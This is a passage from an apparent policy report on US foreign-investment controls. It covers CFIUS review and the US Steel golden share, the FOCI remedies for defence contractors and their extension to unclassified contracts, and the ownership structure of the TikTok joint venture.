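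President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Nippon Steel acquired all the ordinary shares. The agreement committed it to invest $11 billion by 2028 and required US Steel's chief executive and most of its directors to be US citizens.

The US government also received a golden share, a special share that carries vetoes and has no claim on profits. It lets the government appoint one independent director. The company also needs the government's consent to do any of the following:

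- reduce the investment promised in the agreement
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home out of the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- buy competing businesses in the United States
- take certain decisions on closing or idling existing American plants, on trade and labour, and on buying materials from abroad

Trump or a person of his choosing exercises these powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments will do so afterwards.

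According to the Wall Street Journal, in September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick told its chief executive that the administration would use the golden share to veto the plan.

Under CFIUS's definition, the US government probably controls US Steel. The regulation lists special shares as a means of control over important matters, which include plant closures and the level of investment. If the Japanese government held the same share in an American company, CFIUS could review it as a foreign takeover. So although Nippon Steel has all the economic rights and ordinary votes, it shares control with a government that has invested no money.

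It is harder to see how all of these terms protect national security. Plant closures and investment affect how much steel the country can make in a war, which the statute tells the committee to consider. The company's name has no bearing on that, and protecting jobs in Illinois looks more like industrial policy. None of the vetoes deals with secrecy, perhaps because steelmaking has fewer secrets worth stealing than chip design.

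Kirkland & Ellis warn against treating the Nippon Steel case as a template, given the litigation, the publicity and the change of president halfway through. The warning is sensible, but the case still shows the range of outcomes open to the government. The buyer and the target were the same in January and June, but the president had changed, and so had the commitments Nippon Steel was willing to make.

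### Trusted investors, staged deals and funds

The administration has promised faster treatment for investors from friendly countries. Treasury announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 and has since tested it with a sample of frequent filers. Participants answer a long questionnaire before they have a deal to submit, so officials already have background information on them when they file.

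Under the eligibility tests being considered, published in the Federal Register (2026), an investor would need to have filed at least three distinct transactions with CFIUS in the past three years, with at least one ending without objection, and to expect to file another within 12 months. A serious misstatement to CFIUS or breach of a mitigation agreement in the past five years would disqualify it, as would appearing on any of several US sanctions and export blacklists. The programme does not guarantee approval, and CFIUS still called it a pilot in its report on 2025. It suits sovereign wealth funds and large private equity groups that often invest in America, but would not help a foreign company making its first American purchase.

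Other guidance has made deals harder for investors. In May 2023 Treasury published two answers to frequently asked questions. *CFIUS Issues Guidance On Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors* (Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues, 2023) examines both for clients of the law firm Covington. One answer concerned deals done in stages. Young companies often need money quickly, so foreign investors would buy a passive stake at once and wait for CFIUS clearance before taking up a board seat. Treasury said that the deadline for a compulsory filing is counted back from the day the investor receives its first shares. In its example, an investor that acquires 25 per cent on 1 July, but takes control only after the review, must file by 1 June.

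Fagan and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with Treasury's 2020 explanation of the rules, which counted from the first step that was itself a reviewable transaction. They worried about a case in which an investor buys 4.9 per cent and will get a board seat only if the company meets certain targets. The parties might have to file before the first purchase even if the company never meets them. The guidance closes a gap, because an investor that has already paid has some influence over a company that needs more money, even without a formal right. But the delay hurts start-ups most, because they are least able to wait.

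In the other answer, Treasury said it may ask for the identity of every foreign investor in a fund, including limited partners whom the fund has promised to keep anonymous. The committee used to accept summary information from well-known managers in allied countries. Parties have only two or three business days to respond, so a fund has to collect the names before it files. The committee can therefore learn who is behind a private equity fund, information the public cannot get.

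### What the figures show

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 109 | 116 | 140 |
| Declarations cleared | 83 | 91 | 92 |
| Notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn and refiled | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| Notices withdrawn and deal abandoned | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Notices with mitigation or conditions | 35 | 25 | 25 |

A refiled notice counts twice in these totals. In seven of the ten abandoned deals of 2025, the committee had either found no conditions that would resolve its national security concerns or proposed conditions that the parties refused. The other three ended for commercial reasons. Trump's orders on Jupiter and EMCORE were the only prohibitions among the deals filed that year.

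Filing a declaration has become riskier. CFIUS cleared 66 per cent of declarations in 2025, down from 78 per cent the year before, and asked for a full notice in about a quarter of cases. Three lapses in government funding also paused review deadlines for more than 120 days in total, and the official figures for review times leave those days out.

Lawyers disagree about whether the administration is giving up on mitigation. Paul, Weiss sees a downward trend in mitigation since 2023 and suggests that the committee increasingly either clears deals or stops them. Kirkland & Ellis sees no retreat, because the number of mitigated notices did not fall between 2024 and 2025. One year of stable figures cannot settle the question, but the committee's list of possible conditions is not getting shorter. The 2025 list included separate computer networks, limits on which staff may hold certain posts,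 government-approved directors, voting trusts and, for the first time, proxy agreements, under which American citizens exercise the foreign owner's votes.

Supervision is weaker. At the end of 2025 officials were monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and they made 40 site visits during the year, down from 79 in 2024. The funding lapses probably explain much of the drop. Even in 2024, officials made only about one visit for every three agreements.

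### Flexibility against predictability

Case-by-case review lets CFIUS clear a Canadian pension fund and stop a Chinese state fund that wants the same shares on the same terms. The committee can also accept full foreign ownership, as it did at US Steel, where a cap would have ruled out the investment. Review is a small burden for most investors. More than 90 per cent of the deals reviewed over the past five years won approval, about 70 per cent of them in the first phase, according to the notice on the Known Investor Program. These figures leave out purchases that foreign investors never attempted because they expected a refusal.

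Secrecy has advantages too. By law the committee must keep filings confidential, even the fact that the parties have filed, so companies can hand over contracts and technical details they would not show a competitor. But outsiders cannot check the committee's reasoning. Competitors cannot examine the agreements the way Virgin America's rivals did, and the annual report does not disclose what any single agreement requires.

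Investors therefore have little precedent to go on. The committee does not give advisory opinions, even on whether a filing is mandatory. In July 2026 Treasury published a chart of eight kinds of risk, including technology transfer and supply assurance, with sample conditions for each. Investors can use it to see what may concern officials, but not how serious a concern must be to block a deal. Large funds can hire former officials to guess, which gives them an advantage over smaller investors.

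The committee also reviews individual transactions, whereas an airline regulator supervises a company for as long as it holds a licence. Under the examples in the regulations, a foreign state does not make a reviewable investment by signing a long-term contract to buy a company's entire output or by licensing its technology. A foreign bank that only lends to the company normally doesn't either. An AI developer could therefore depend on a foreign customer for most of its revenue without any filing. Once the committee has cleared a stake, the safe harbour holds even if the company becomes far more important to national security after the investment.

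Export controls can cover some of what CFIUS misses, because they govern access to a technology no matter who owns the company. They can also be faster. The June order to Anthropic took effect without interagency review, and the official in charge of export controls told a congressional hearing that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). CFIUS must put the same kind of question to nine agencies within fixed deadlines, and it can normally impose lasting terms only after a written risk analysis. This makes CFIUS slower, but it gives the company a chance to argue its case before the government acts.

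## Defence contractors: foreign owners kept away from classified work

CFIUS normally reviews an investment once, but American companies that handle classified information must account for their foreign ties for as long as they handle it. Each needs a facility clearance, a government decision that the company may access classified information. Foreigners may own the whole company, as long as they cannot use their position to obtain secrets or disrupt classified contracts.

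### What counts as foreign influence

The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the rules for cleared companies. Five bodies apply them: the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most military suppliers deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department.

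A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreigner has the power to decide matters of management or operations in a way that could give someone unauthorised access to classified information or damage the company's performance of a classified contract. The power may come from shares, contracts or influence over the choice of directors. As under the CFIUS rules, it counts even if the foreigner has not used it.

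The FOCI test is narrower than the American airline test because it is tied to specific harms. Virgin Group had to give up a veto over Virgin America's dividends, but the same veto at a missile manufacturer would count as FOCI only if it could expose secrets or disrupt a classified contract.

The test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) has no percentage threshold. Officials weigh factors including any record of espionage against American targets, the sensitivity of the information the company would handle, whether a foreign government owns part of the company, and any security agreements between the United States and the owner's country. They could therefore reach very different decisions about identical stakes held by a Norwegian pension fund and a Chinese state fund.

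### What a company must report

Companies disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). A company must say whether:

- foreigners own 5 per cent or more of any class of its shares
- it owns 10 per cent or more of a foreign business
- foreigners sit on its board, work in its management or could control who does
- it has contracts or other arrangements with foreigners
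- it owes money to foreigners or has guaranteed a debt to them
- one foreign source provided at least 5 per cent of its revenue or net income in the last financial year, or all foreign sources together provided at least 15 per cent
- any of its managers also hold positions with foreigners or advise them

A final question covers any other fact that suggests a foreigner could influence the company.

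Because the 5 per cent threshold applies to each class of shares, it can catch very small stakes. For example, a company with 10 million ordinary shares and 100,000 preference shares must report a foreign fund that owns 5,000 preference shares, or about 0.05 per cent of all the company's shares. Companies are also instructed to identify investors from the same country who together hold 5 per cent, a group that CFIUS's control test could miss.

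The questions on debt and revenue cover lenders and customers who own no shares. A loan from an American bank counts as foreign debt if foreigners own or control the bank. The company must describe what it has pledged as security, what happens if it defaults and whether the lender could take over its operations. A defence contractor that depended on one foreign customer, as DHL Airways did, would have to report that customer, and officials could make it find other customers.

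The GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), revised in February, still has nine questions. Answering "yes" to any of them opens a review, but a company does not lose its clearance for that alone. It can lose its clearance for a false answer, and knowingly giving one is a crime.

Jones explains in *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article for a recruitment site, that nobody at the company may handle classified material until the review ends favourably. This rule applies to new applicants, but a company that already has a clearance may keep it while it negotiates remedies in good faith, unless there are signs that secrets are at risk. The company must notify officials as soon as it begins talks on a sale to a foreign buyer, and send them a plan for dealing with the buyer's influence. If the two sides cannot agree on a plan, officials may recommend a full CFIUS investigation of the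 sale.

### Five remedies for foreign ownership

If the problem is a loan or a contract, officials can ask the company to end it, change its terms or earn more of its income at home. Foreign shareholdings call for other remedies, which become stricter as the owner's power grows:

| Remedy | When officials use it | What the foreign owner gives up | Can the company handle the most sensitive information? |
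|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Access to classified information | Yes |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Access to classified information; at least one independent American must join the board | Yes |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Access to classified information and a majority on the board | Only with special approval, unless the company is exempt |
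| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Its votes and its seats on the board | Yes |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Its votes, its board seats and legal title to the shares | Yes |

A board resolution is little more than a formal promise by the company's directors. They name the foreign shareholder, describe its shares and certify that it will not have access to classified information. They must confirm every year that the arrangement still works.

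Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner can have representatives on the company's board. On a board of nine, it could have up to four, who could debate and vote on budgets, factories and acquisitions. They could not outvote the other five directors or see the classified work.

Proxy agreements and voting trusts keep the foreign owner off the board. Government-approved American citizens join the board instead and cast the owner's votes as they see fit. The two arrangements differ little in practice. Under a voting trust, the trustees become the legal owners of the shares, as Virgin Group's trustee did at Virgin America. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps legal ownership and transfers only the votes.

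The owner may keep the right to approve a few drastic steps, such as merging, filing for bankruptcy, selling the company's main assets or pledging them to a lender. Most of these resemble the vetoes that CFIUS allows minority investors.

None of the five remedies limits dividends or the price the owner may receive for its shares. The regulation describes an owner under a proxy agreement or voting trust as keeping only "the status of a beneficiary". The sole owner of a company that makes $50 million a year is still entitled to all $50 million, but may have to wait for it because the proxy holders sit on the board that decides when to pay dividends and how much to reinvest.

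The defence rules let foreign owners receive profits because paying a dividend doesn't reveal classified information. An airline-style cap on capital would exclude an owner that invested too much, even if it had no votes and knew nothing about the work. The rules do guard against financial dependence by requiring a company under a proxy agreement or voting trust to be financially viable without its foreign owner. Otherwise, the owner could withhold money to regain the influence it gave up with its votes.

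### Directors, committees and separate networks

These remedies rely on a small number of American citizens. Outside directors, trustees and proxy holders must live in the United States, hold a security clearance and have had no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner. They can serve for years and still count as independent, because the regulation does not treat service under the agreement as earlier involvement. The rule avoids constant turnover, but a director who has spent ten years on a well-paid board may be reluctant to report the company.

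Every company under an agreement, proxy or trust must also have a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors, trustees or proxy holders, and the executives on the board who hold clearances. The foreign owner's representatives are excluded. The committee oversees the protection of classified information and makes sure that violations are investigated and reported to the government. Its chairman must agree before management can appoint or replace the company's security officer, so the foreign parent cannot remove the officer on its own.

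Officials usually add detailed plans for daily work. A technology control plan governs what foreign employees and visitors can reach, through measures such as distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. An electronic communications plan shows which networks the company shares with its parent and which it keeps separate, and covers details such as firewalls, remote maintenance and email servers. The two companies also need a plan if they want to share services such as payroll or purchasing. They generally cannot have offices at the same address.

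The controls reduce some of the commercial benefits of owning the company. A parent that buys an American radar manufacturer will often want to combine the two companies' research teams, computer systems and suppliers, but the controls may prevent this. The parent still receives the same share of the profits, though the profits may be smaller.

Special security agreements also restrict access to what the regulation calls proscribed information, which covers top-secret material, special access programmes, intelligence sources and methods, nuclear weapons data and the codes that protect government communications. Before a company under such an agreement can handle any of it, officials must decide that access would be consistent with national security. If another agency controls the information, as the National Security Agency does for codes, that agency must also agree. Under the Code of Federal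 Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, it has 30 days to reply, but can take longer if it asks for more details.

This approval is called a national interest determination. A foreign owner that keeps its board seats may have to wait for each one. If it instead hands its votes to proxy holders, the company can compete for any classified contract. Companies have disliked the procedure. When the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the government's system for classified information, revised its rules, it received seven sets of comments from companies, trade associations and law firms. Most concerned these determinations and the remedies for foreign ownership (ISOO, 2018).

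In 2018, Congress removed the requirement for some companies from allied countries, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The exemption covers certain members of the National Technology and Industrial Base that operate under special security agreements. The base is a legal grouping of defence suppliers in the United States and a few close allies, including Britain.

### BAE Systems Inc. and Leonardo DRS

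BAE Systems Inc. is a major supplier to the Pentagon, and its products include armoured vehicles and electronic warfare equipment. It is wholly owned by BAE Systems plc, Britain's largest defence company, and operates under a special security agreement. Its board includes representatives of the British parent and American outside directors. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, became its chairman in 2012.

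Suppose one of its American factories designs a classified device to jam enemy radar. The British parent can review the factory's finances, argue for or against expanding it and collect its profits. The parent's engineers in England cannot see the design unless the US government authorises it. The parent's representatives could not force the board to move the work to England. The security committee would have to report any attempt to get round the controls.

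The arrangement has not stopped BAE from growing in the United States. The law firm Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) lists deals its lawyers have worked on, including BAE's purchases of Ball Aerospace for $5.5 billion and of military GPS and radio businesses for about $2 billion together. American officials would probably not have allowed these purchases if they distrusted the company. But Britain is one of America's closest allies and shares much of its intelligence, so BAE's record is weak evidence of how the same agreement would work with an owner from a rival state.

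In Britain, BAE's articles of association prevent any foreign shareholder from holding more than 15 per cent of the votes, and the government holds a golden share that stops the company from removing the limit. The United States, by contrast, lets BAE own all of its American subsidiary but restricts the parent's access to classified work.

Leonardo DRS, an American maker of military electronics, spent years under a proxy agreement that required its owner, the Italian defence group Leonardo, to leave its votes to American proxy holders. The government's FOCI directive says that proxy agreements and voting trusts can neutralise control by a foreign government, but does not say this of special security agreements. Leonardo's largest shareholder is the Italian state, which was probably a reason for the stricter remedy.

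In November 2022 DRS merged with RADA, an Israeli radar company, and listed its shares on the stock market. Leonardo kept about four-fifths of the shares. A special security agreement replaced the proxy agreement, so Leonardo could now have its own representatives on the board. The rules let officials loosen or tighten such controls, without forcing a sale, when a company's ownership or debts change or when the intelligence threat from a foreign country changes.

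### Weak supervision

The controls depend heavily on companies reporting their own problems. Officials must meet each security committee at least once a year, and its chairman must submit an annual report on any breaches. A contractor would lose its classified work if it lost its clearance, which gives it a strong reason to follow the rules but also a reason to keep quiet about a mistake.

In 2005, GAO found that the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, could not be sure it was adequately supervising companies under foreign influence. The agency oversaw more than 11,000 cleared facilities at the time. Some contractors took months to report foreign transactions, and one foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protective measures were in place. Field staff lacked training and research tools, and the agency did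 not collect the information it needed to judge whether the remedies worked.

In 2018 GAO reported that the agency had been unable to carry out security reviews at about 60 per cent of cleared facilities in the 2016 financial year. This figure covers all cleared facilities, most of which have no foreign owner, and companies under FOCI agreements may have received more attention. Both audits give good reason to doubt that officials would notice a breach quickly, but because they measured supervision rather than leaks, they do not show how often foreign owners have obtained secrets.

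### The extension to unclassified contracts

The FOCI regime was designed for classified work, but military suppliers also hold sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings and maintenance data. In section 847 of the defence act for the 2020 financial year, Congress told the Pentagon to extend FOCI checks to contracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not they involve classified information.

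The Pentagon has been slow to finish the contracting rule, which was originally due in 2021 according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. It issued internal instructions in May 2024 and published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 7 May. Comments closed on 6 July, and the Pentagon had not issued a final rule by early December.

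Under the proposal, a bidder would have to submit Form 328 and contact details for its beneficial owners before making an offer. Officials could not award the contract unless the government's database listed the bidder as eligible. If officials found a risk that they could remove by imposing conditions, the bidder would have to accept those conditions when it won the contract and put them in place within 90 days. Subcontractors with work worth more than $5 million would face the same checks.

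Companies would also have to keep the information up to date for the whole contract. They would have to report any change that might place them under foreign influence within three business days of discovering it.

The Pentagon estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies. It reached this rough figure by taking the average number of companies that won contracts of the relevant size each year, 3,774, and multiplying by ten to allow for rival bidders and subcontractors. It expects 57 per cent of the affected companies to be small businesses. Its cost estimates cover filling in and checking forms but not the remedies, which could cost a small supplier far more if it had to separate its computer network from a foreign investor's.

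DCSA handles about 2,000 FOCI cases a year and expects about 41,000 once the rule is fully in force, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Recent DCSA Updates Regarding Expansion of FOCI Requirements to Unclassified Government Contracts*. To avoid holding up purchases, it plans to let companies sign a commitment letter and adopt temporary measures while they negotiate permanent ones. That would help contractors, but it would also let foreign-owned companies start work before the full protections are in place, which GAO criticised in 2005.

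In June 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley proposed lowering the threshold to $500,000, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put the change into its defence bill for the 2027 financial year. Covington reported in July that the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote. The committee also wants a Pentagon office to trace money from hostile countries through complicated ownership structures. A lower threshold would cover more small suppliers, but it would add to a caseload that is already set to grow twentyfold.

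The proposed rule mostly exempts commercial products and services. A frontier AI developer that sold the Pentagon the same model it sells to other customers would therefore probably escape the checks, even if it had large foreign shareholders. A system built specially for the military would be harder to describe as commercial. The exemption does not apply if a senior official decides that a contract puts sensitive data, systems or processes at risk. The Pentagon had not yet named that official when it published the proposal. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reported that procurement lawyers and trade groups had complained that the exemption was unclear.

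## TikTok: a sale built around a 20 per cent threshold

American officials let foreign groups own defence contractors as long as approved Americans keep the owners away from classified work. In 2021 and 2022 they tried to negotiate a similar arrangement with ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the video app TikTok. The talks failed, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave it up. ByteDance now holds 19.9 per cent of the American company set up to take over the app, just below the 20 per cent stake that would have broken the law.

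### From the 2020 order to the 2024 Act

President Trump acted against TikTok twice in August 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). He first used emergency economic powers to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect. Days after issuing the first order, and after a CFIUS review, he ordered ByteDance to sell everything that supported TikTok's American operations. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the appeals court paused the case so that the Biden administration could look for a remedy short of a sale.

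ByteDance and the government then spent two years negotiating a national security agreement. ByteDance would not agree to stop collecting American users' data or sending it to China, where its engineers used it to train TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Officials also doubted that they could monitor what the American subsidiary shared with its parent. A radar manufacturer can keep its secrets on a separate network and still make radars, but TikTok was harder to isolate because its main product was an algorithm that learned from the data officials wanted to protect.

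Chinese law requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work. *House Report 118-417* warned that hostile states could use apps like TikTok to gather data on Americans, spy on them and spread propaganda. In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal government devices. A wider law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, followed on 24 April 2024.

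### The Act's test of control

The Act makes it illegal to distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States. The ban applies to app stores and hosting companies, and users commit no offence. Fines can reach $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the text, so nobody had to prove that China controlled them. The president can add other apps with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls the company and the app seriously threatens national security. A company counts as controlled by an adversary if any of these is true:

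- it has its headquarters or main place of business in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is organised under the law of one of them
- persons from those countries together own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly
- such persons direct or control it

The second condition is an ownership cap and the third is a test of control. A Chinese fund with 12 per cent and a Russian fund with 8 per cent would together reach the cap, even if they were unrelated. CFIUS would not add up the holdings of unrelated investors. A Chinese company with 5 per cent would be below the cap, but the third condition would still apply if that company controlled the business.

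ByteDance could save the app through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the president to find that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that the sale rules out any operational relationship between the American business and its former affiliates in the adversary state. Under the Act, such relationships include data-sharing agreements and "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". ByteDance could therefore sell every share and still fail the test if its engineers kept running the algorithm.

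The deadline was 19 January 2025. The president could extend it once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress and binding agreements.

### What the Supreme Court decided

ByteDance, TikTok and a group of users argued that the Act violated the right to free speech. The appeals court rejected the challenge in December 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the Act on 17 January 2025 without a dissent.

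The justices said that the Act regulated TikTok only by requiring a change of owner. No one had shown them a case in which the Court treated a rule on corporate control as a direct restriction on speech, and they were reluctant to create one. Because a ban would burden millions of users, they assumed without deciding that free-speech protections applied, and asked whether the Act passed a moderately demanding test.

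The Act passed First Amendment scrutiny because it depended on who controlled the platform, not on what people posted there, so TikTok could not have escaped the ban by changing its content. The Supreme Court held that stopping China from collecting Americans' data was enough on its own to justify the Act. The Court upheld the ban on cooperation over the algorithm for the same reason, since ByteDance trained the algorithm on that data.

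The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw, but the Court declined to rule on this. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was wary of the argument, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court added that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry, so the decision offers only limited support for ownership rules on companies whose chatbots produce text.

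### Five extensions

TikTok went offline on 18 January 2025 and returned within hours, after Trump, then president-elect, promised more time. On his first day in office he delayed enforcement by 75 days. He then issued four more extensions, of 75, 90, 90 and 120 days, the last in September. None came with the certification the Act required, according to the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit against the government.

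Trump also told the attorney general not to enforce the Act. The Justice Department wrote to reassure the companies that kept TikTok running. Savage listed Akamai, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile among the recipients. Oracle later became one of the buyers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objected that the department's reasoning would let a president cancel Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient.

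### Who owns the joint venture

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last extension was due to run out, Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported. The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. An internal memo reported by Fortune (2025) gave the division of its shares:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Oracle, an American software company | 15% |
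| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| Other new investors | 5% |

Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX are the managing investors. VideoAge International reported that the holders of the remaining 35.1 per cent include the French firm NJJ Capital, the family office of the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell, and Vastmere Strategic Investments. Vastmere is an affiliate of Susquehanna, an American trading firm and long-standing ByteDance shareholder.

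ByteDance is the joint venture's largest single shareholder. Together with affiliates of its investors, it owns exactly half of the company. Those investors are free to vote against ByteDance, but they have a financial interest on both sides of any dispute between the two companies.

Most of the seven directors are American. The board includes Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business, and executives from Oracle, Silver Lake and Susquehanna, according to NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized*. TechInformed, citing a White House summary, reported that ByteDance may choose one director and has no seat on the security committee.

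ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data. Oracle stores that data. The joint venture decides what content to remove, and its security programme also covers other ByteDance apps in the United States, including the video editor CapCut.

ByteDance's wholly owned American companies kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing, which Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* described as the platform's main source of revenue. They also manage the links between the American app and TikTok elsewhere. The investors bought responsibility for data and moderation, but much of the commercial business stayed with ByteDance. This may help to explain the reported valuation of about $14 billion, which critics call absurdly low.

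### Testing the sale against the number

ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake is a tenth of a percentage point under the cap. The cap covers the combined direct and indirect stakes of all holders from the four named states, so the total would reach 20 per cent if Chinese investors owned 0.1 per cent of the joint venture through one of the other funds. The Act does not explain how to count a holding that passes through several funds.

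The Act treats ByteDance as Chinese because it is based in China, although Susquehanna and other non-Chinese investors own part of it. If officials traced ownership to individuals, as the European Commission does with airlines, the Chinese share of the joint venture would be smaller than 19.9 per cent.

The Justice Department has relied heavily on the 20 per cent threshold in the 2024 Act. In July 2026 it published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion on whether federal employees could use the app again. The 2022 ban covers apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance but sets no percentage. The lawyers decided that "owned" meant a controlling stake. They argued that people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because of his extra votes, and would not say the same of an ordinary shareholder. They also cited the 20 per cent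 threshold as evidence that Congress was concerned with control in both laws.

The lawyers acknowledged the counterargument that Congress wrote an exception for divestitures into the 2024 Act but not into the 2022 ban. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the opinion for deciding that "owned" no longer means owned. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) nevertheless lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices in August.

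Staying below 20 per cent satisfies only one part of the Act's definition, because a smaller shareholder may still direct the company. ByteDance probably doesn't direct it through votes, since it picks one of the seven directors. Any direction would have to come through the licence and the services ByteDance provides.

### Testing it against the purpose

The best argument that control has passed concerns data. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that a minority shareholder cannot undo security policies that a majority of the board has adopted. The joint venture trains the algorithm on data held in the United States, so ByteDance no longer needs that data in China to train it. If these safeguards work, they address the one danger on which the Supreme Court relied.

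Most of the facts in the opinion came from a letter by the joint venture's own general counsel. The lawyers also concluded that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app, because the joint venture was retraining its algorithm. Retraining changes which videos the software recommends, but ByteDance wrote the software and still owns it.

The plaintiffs in *Tan v. Trump* say that very little has changed. Two of them hold shares in the parent companies of YouTube and Instagram, and the third is an anonymous former ByteDance employee. They allege that the joint venture has too few engineers to maintain the app, that it uses ByteDance's internal software, legal staff and personnel staff, and that ByteDance employees still obtain aggregated data on American users. These claims come from people with a financial interest in the case, and no court has tested them.

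The *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* makes two points that are easier to check. When the petition was filed, Apple's and Google's app stores listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app. In 2024, while fighting the Act, TikTok told the appeals court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn its code and would also need ByteDance's software tools, which the Act prohibited. Either TikTok exaggerated in 2024 or the joint venture depends on ByteDance today.

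The deal is hardest to reconcile with the ban on cooperation over the algorithm. A one-off licence, after which the joint venture ran its own copy without help, might be defensible. If ByteDance supplies updates or can withdraw the licence, the two companies are cooperating on the algorithm's operation in the ordinary sense. The US Department of Transportation was tougher on Virgin America, which had to secure the freedom to fly without the Virgin name, even though a name is easier to replace than a recommendation system.

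Fortune (2026) observed that the outcome looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. ByteDance gave up more this time, including four-fifths of the shares in the joint venture, but the arrangement still relies on outsiders to supervise ByteDance's technology.

Congress has been slow to take a position. Feiner found that when the deal closed, the lawmakers who had passed the Act still seemed unsure what it did. After the Justice Department's opinion, one senator called the decision "deeply concerning" (Combs, *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*, 2026). The House committee on China scheduled a September hearing with the joint venture's security chief (The News International, *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny*, 2026). Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research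 group, was blunter. She saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in letting officials install the app (EPIC, *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next*, 2026).

The courts may never decide whether the divestiture qualified. In *Tan v. Trump* the government argues that the plaintiffs sued too late and have suffered no injury that a court can remedy. In July 2026 the appeals court left those objections to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. Unlike Virgin America's competitors, TikTok's could not contest the terms before approval, because the Act leaves the decision to the president.

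### Naming hostile states

Airline ownership caps treat a Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state fund alike. The United States has restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than a century, as the House report pointed out, but the 2024 Act applies only to four countries. MGX is not from any of them, so it could take a stake in the joint venture as part of the remedy. ByteDance and MGX together hold 34.9 per cent of the venture. If votes follow shares, those two stakes alone, without NJJ's, would exceed the foreign-ownership limit for a US airline.

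This design fits lawmakers' main concern, which was that Beijing would use Chinese law to demand data from a Chinese company. An Emirati investor isn't subject to those demands. Excluding all foreign investors would have shrunk the pool of buyers for a very large business without making the data safer.

But the Act has no test for the aims of an unlisted state. MGX is a managing investor in a platform that shapes what 170 million Americans watch, and it also owns stakes in frontier AI developers. Abu Dhabi has its own foreign policy, which may not always match Washington's. CFIUS could consider that when reviewing a particular investment, but under the Act a government that moved closer to Beijing would stay off the list until Congress changed the law.

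The president's power to decide which sale qualifies also gives him influence over who may buy. According to the *Tan* plaintiffs, Frank McCourt, an American businessman, offered $20 billion for TikTok's American assets, $6 billion more than the winning group paid. They allege that the White House rejected his bid in favour of investors with financial ties to Trump. One of their examples is MGX, which used a cryptocurrency issued by the Trump family's company to make a $2 billion investment. VideoAge International cited reports that the US government would receive about $10 billion from the new investors.

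## Chinese technology companies: control by contract, relocation and 50 per cent rules

ByteDance kept a role in TikTok's American business through a licence as well as its shares. Many Chinese internet companies rely much more heavily on contracts, which let them control a licensed business without owning any of its shares. They use this arrangement, the variable interest entity (VIE), to raise foreign money for businesses that Chinese law closes to foreign shareholders.

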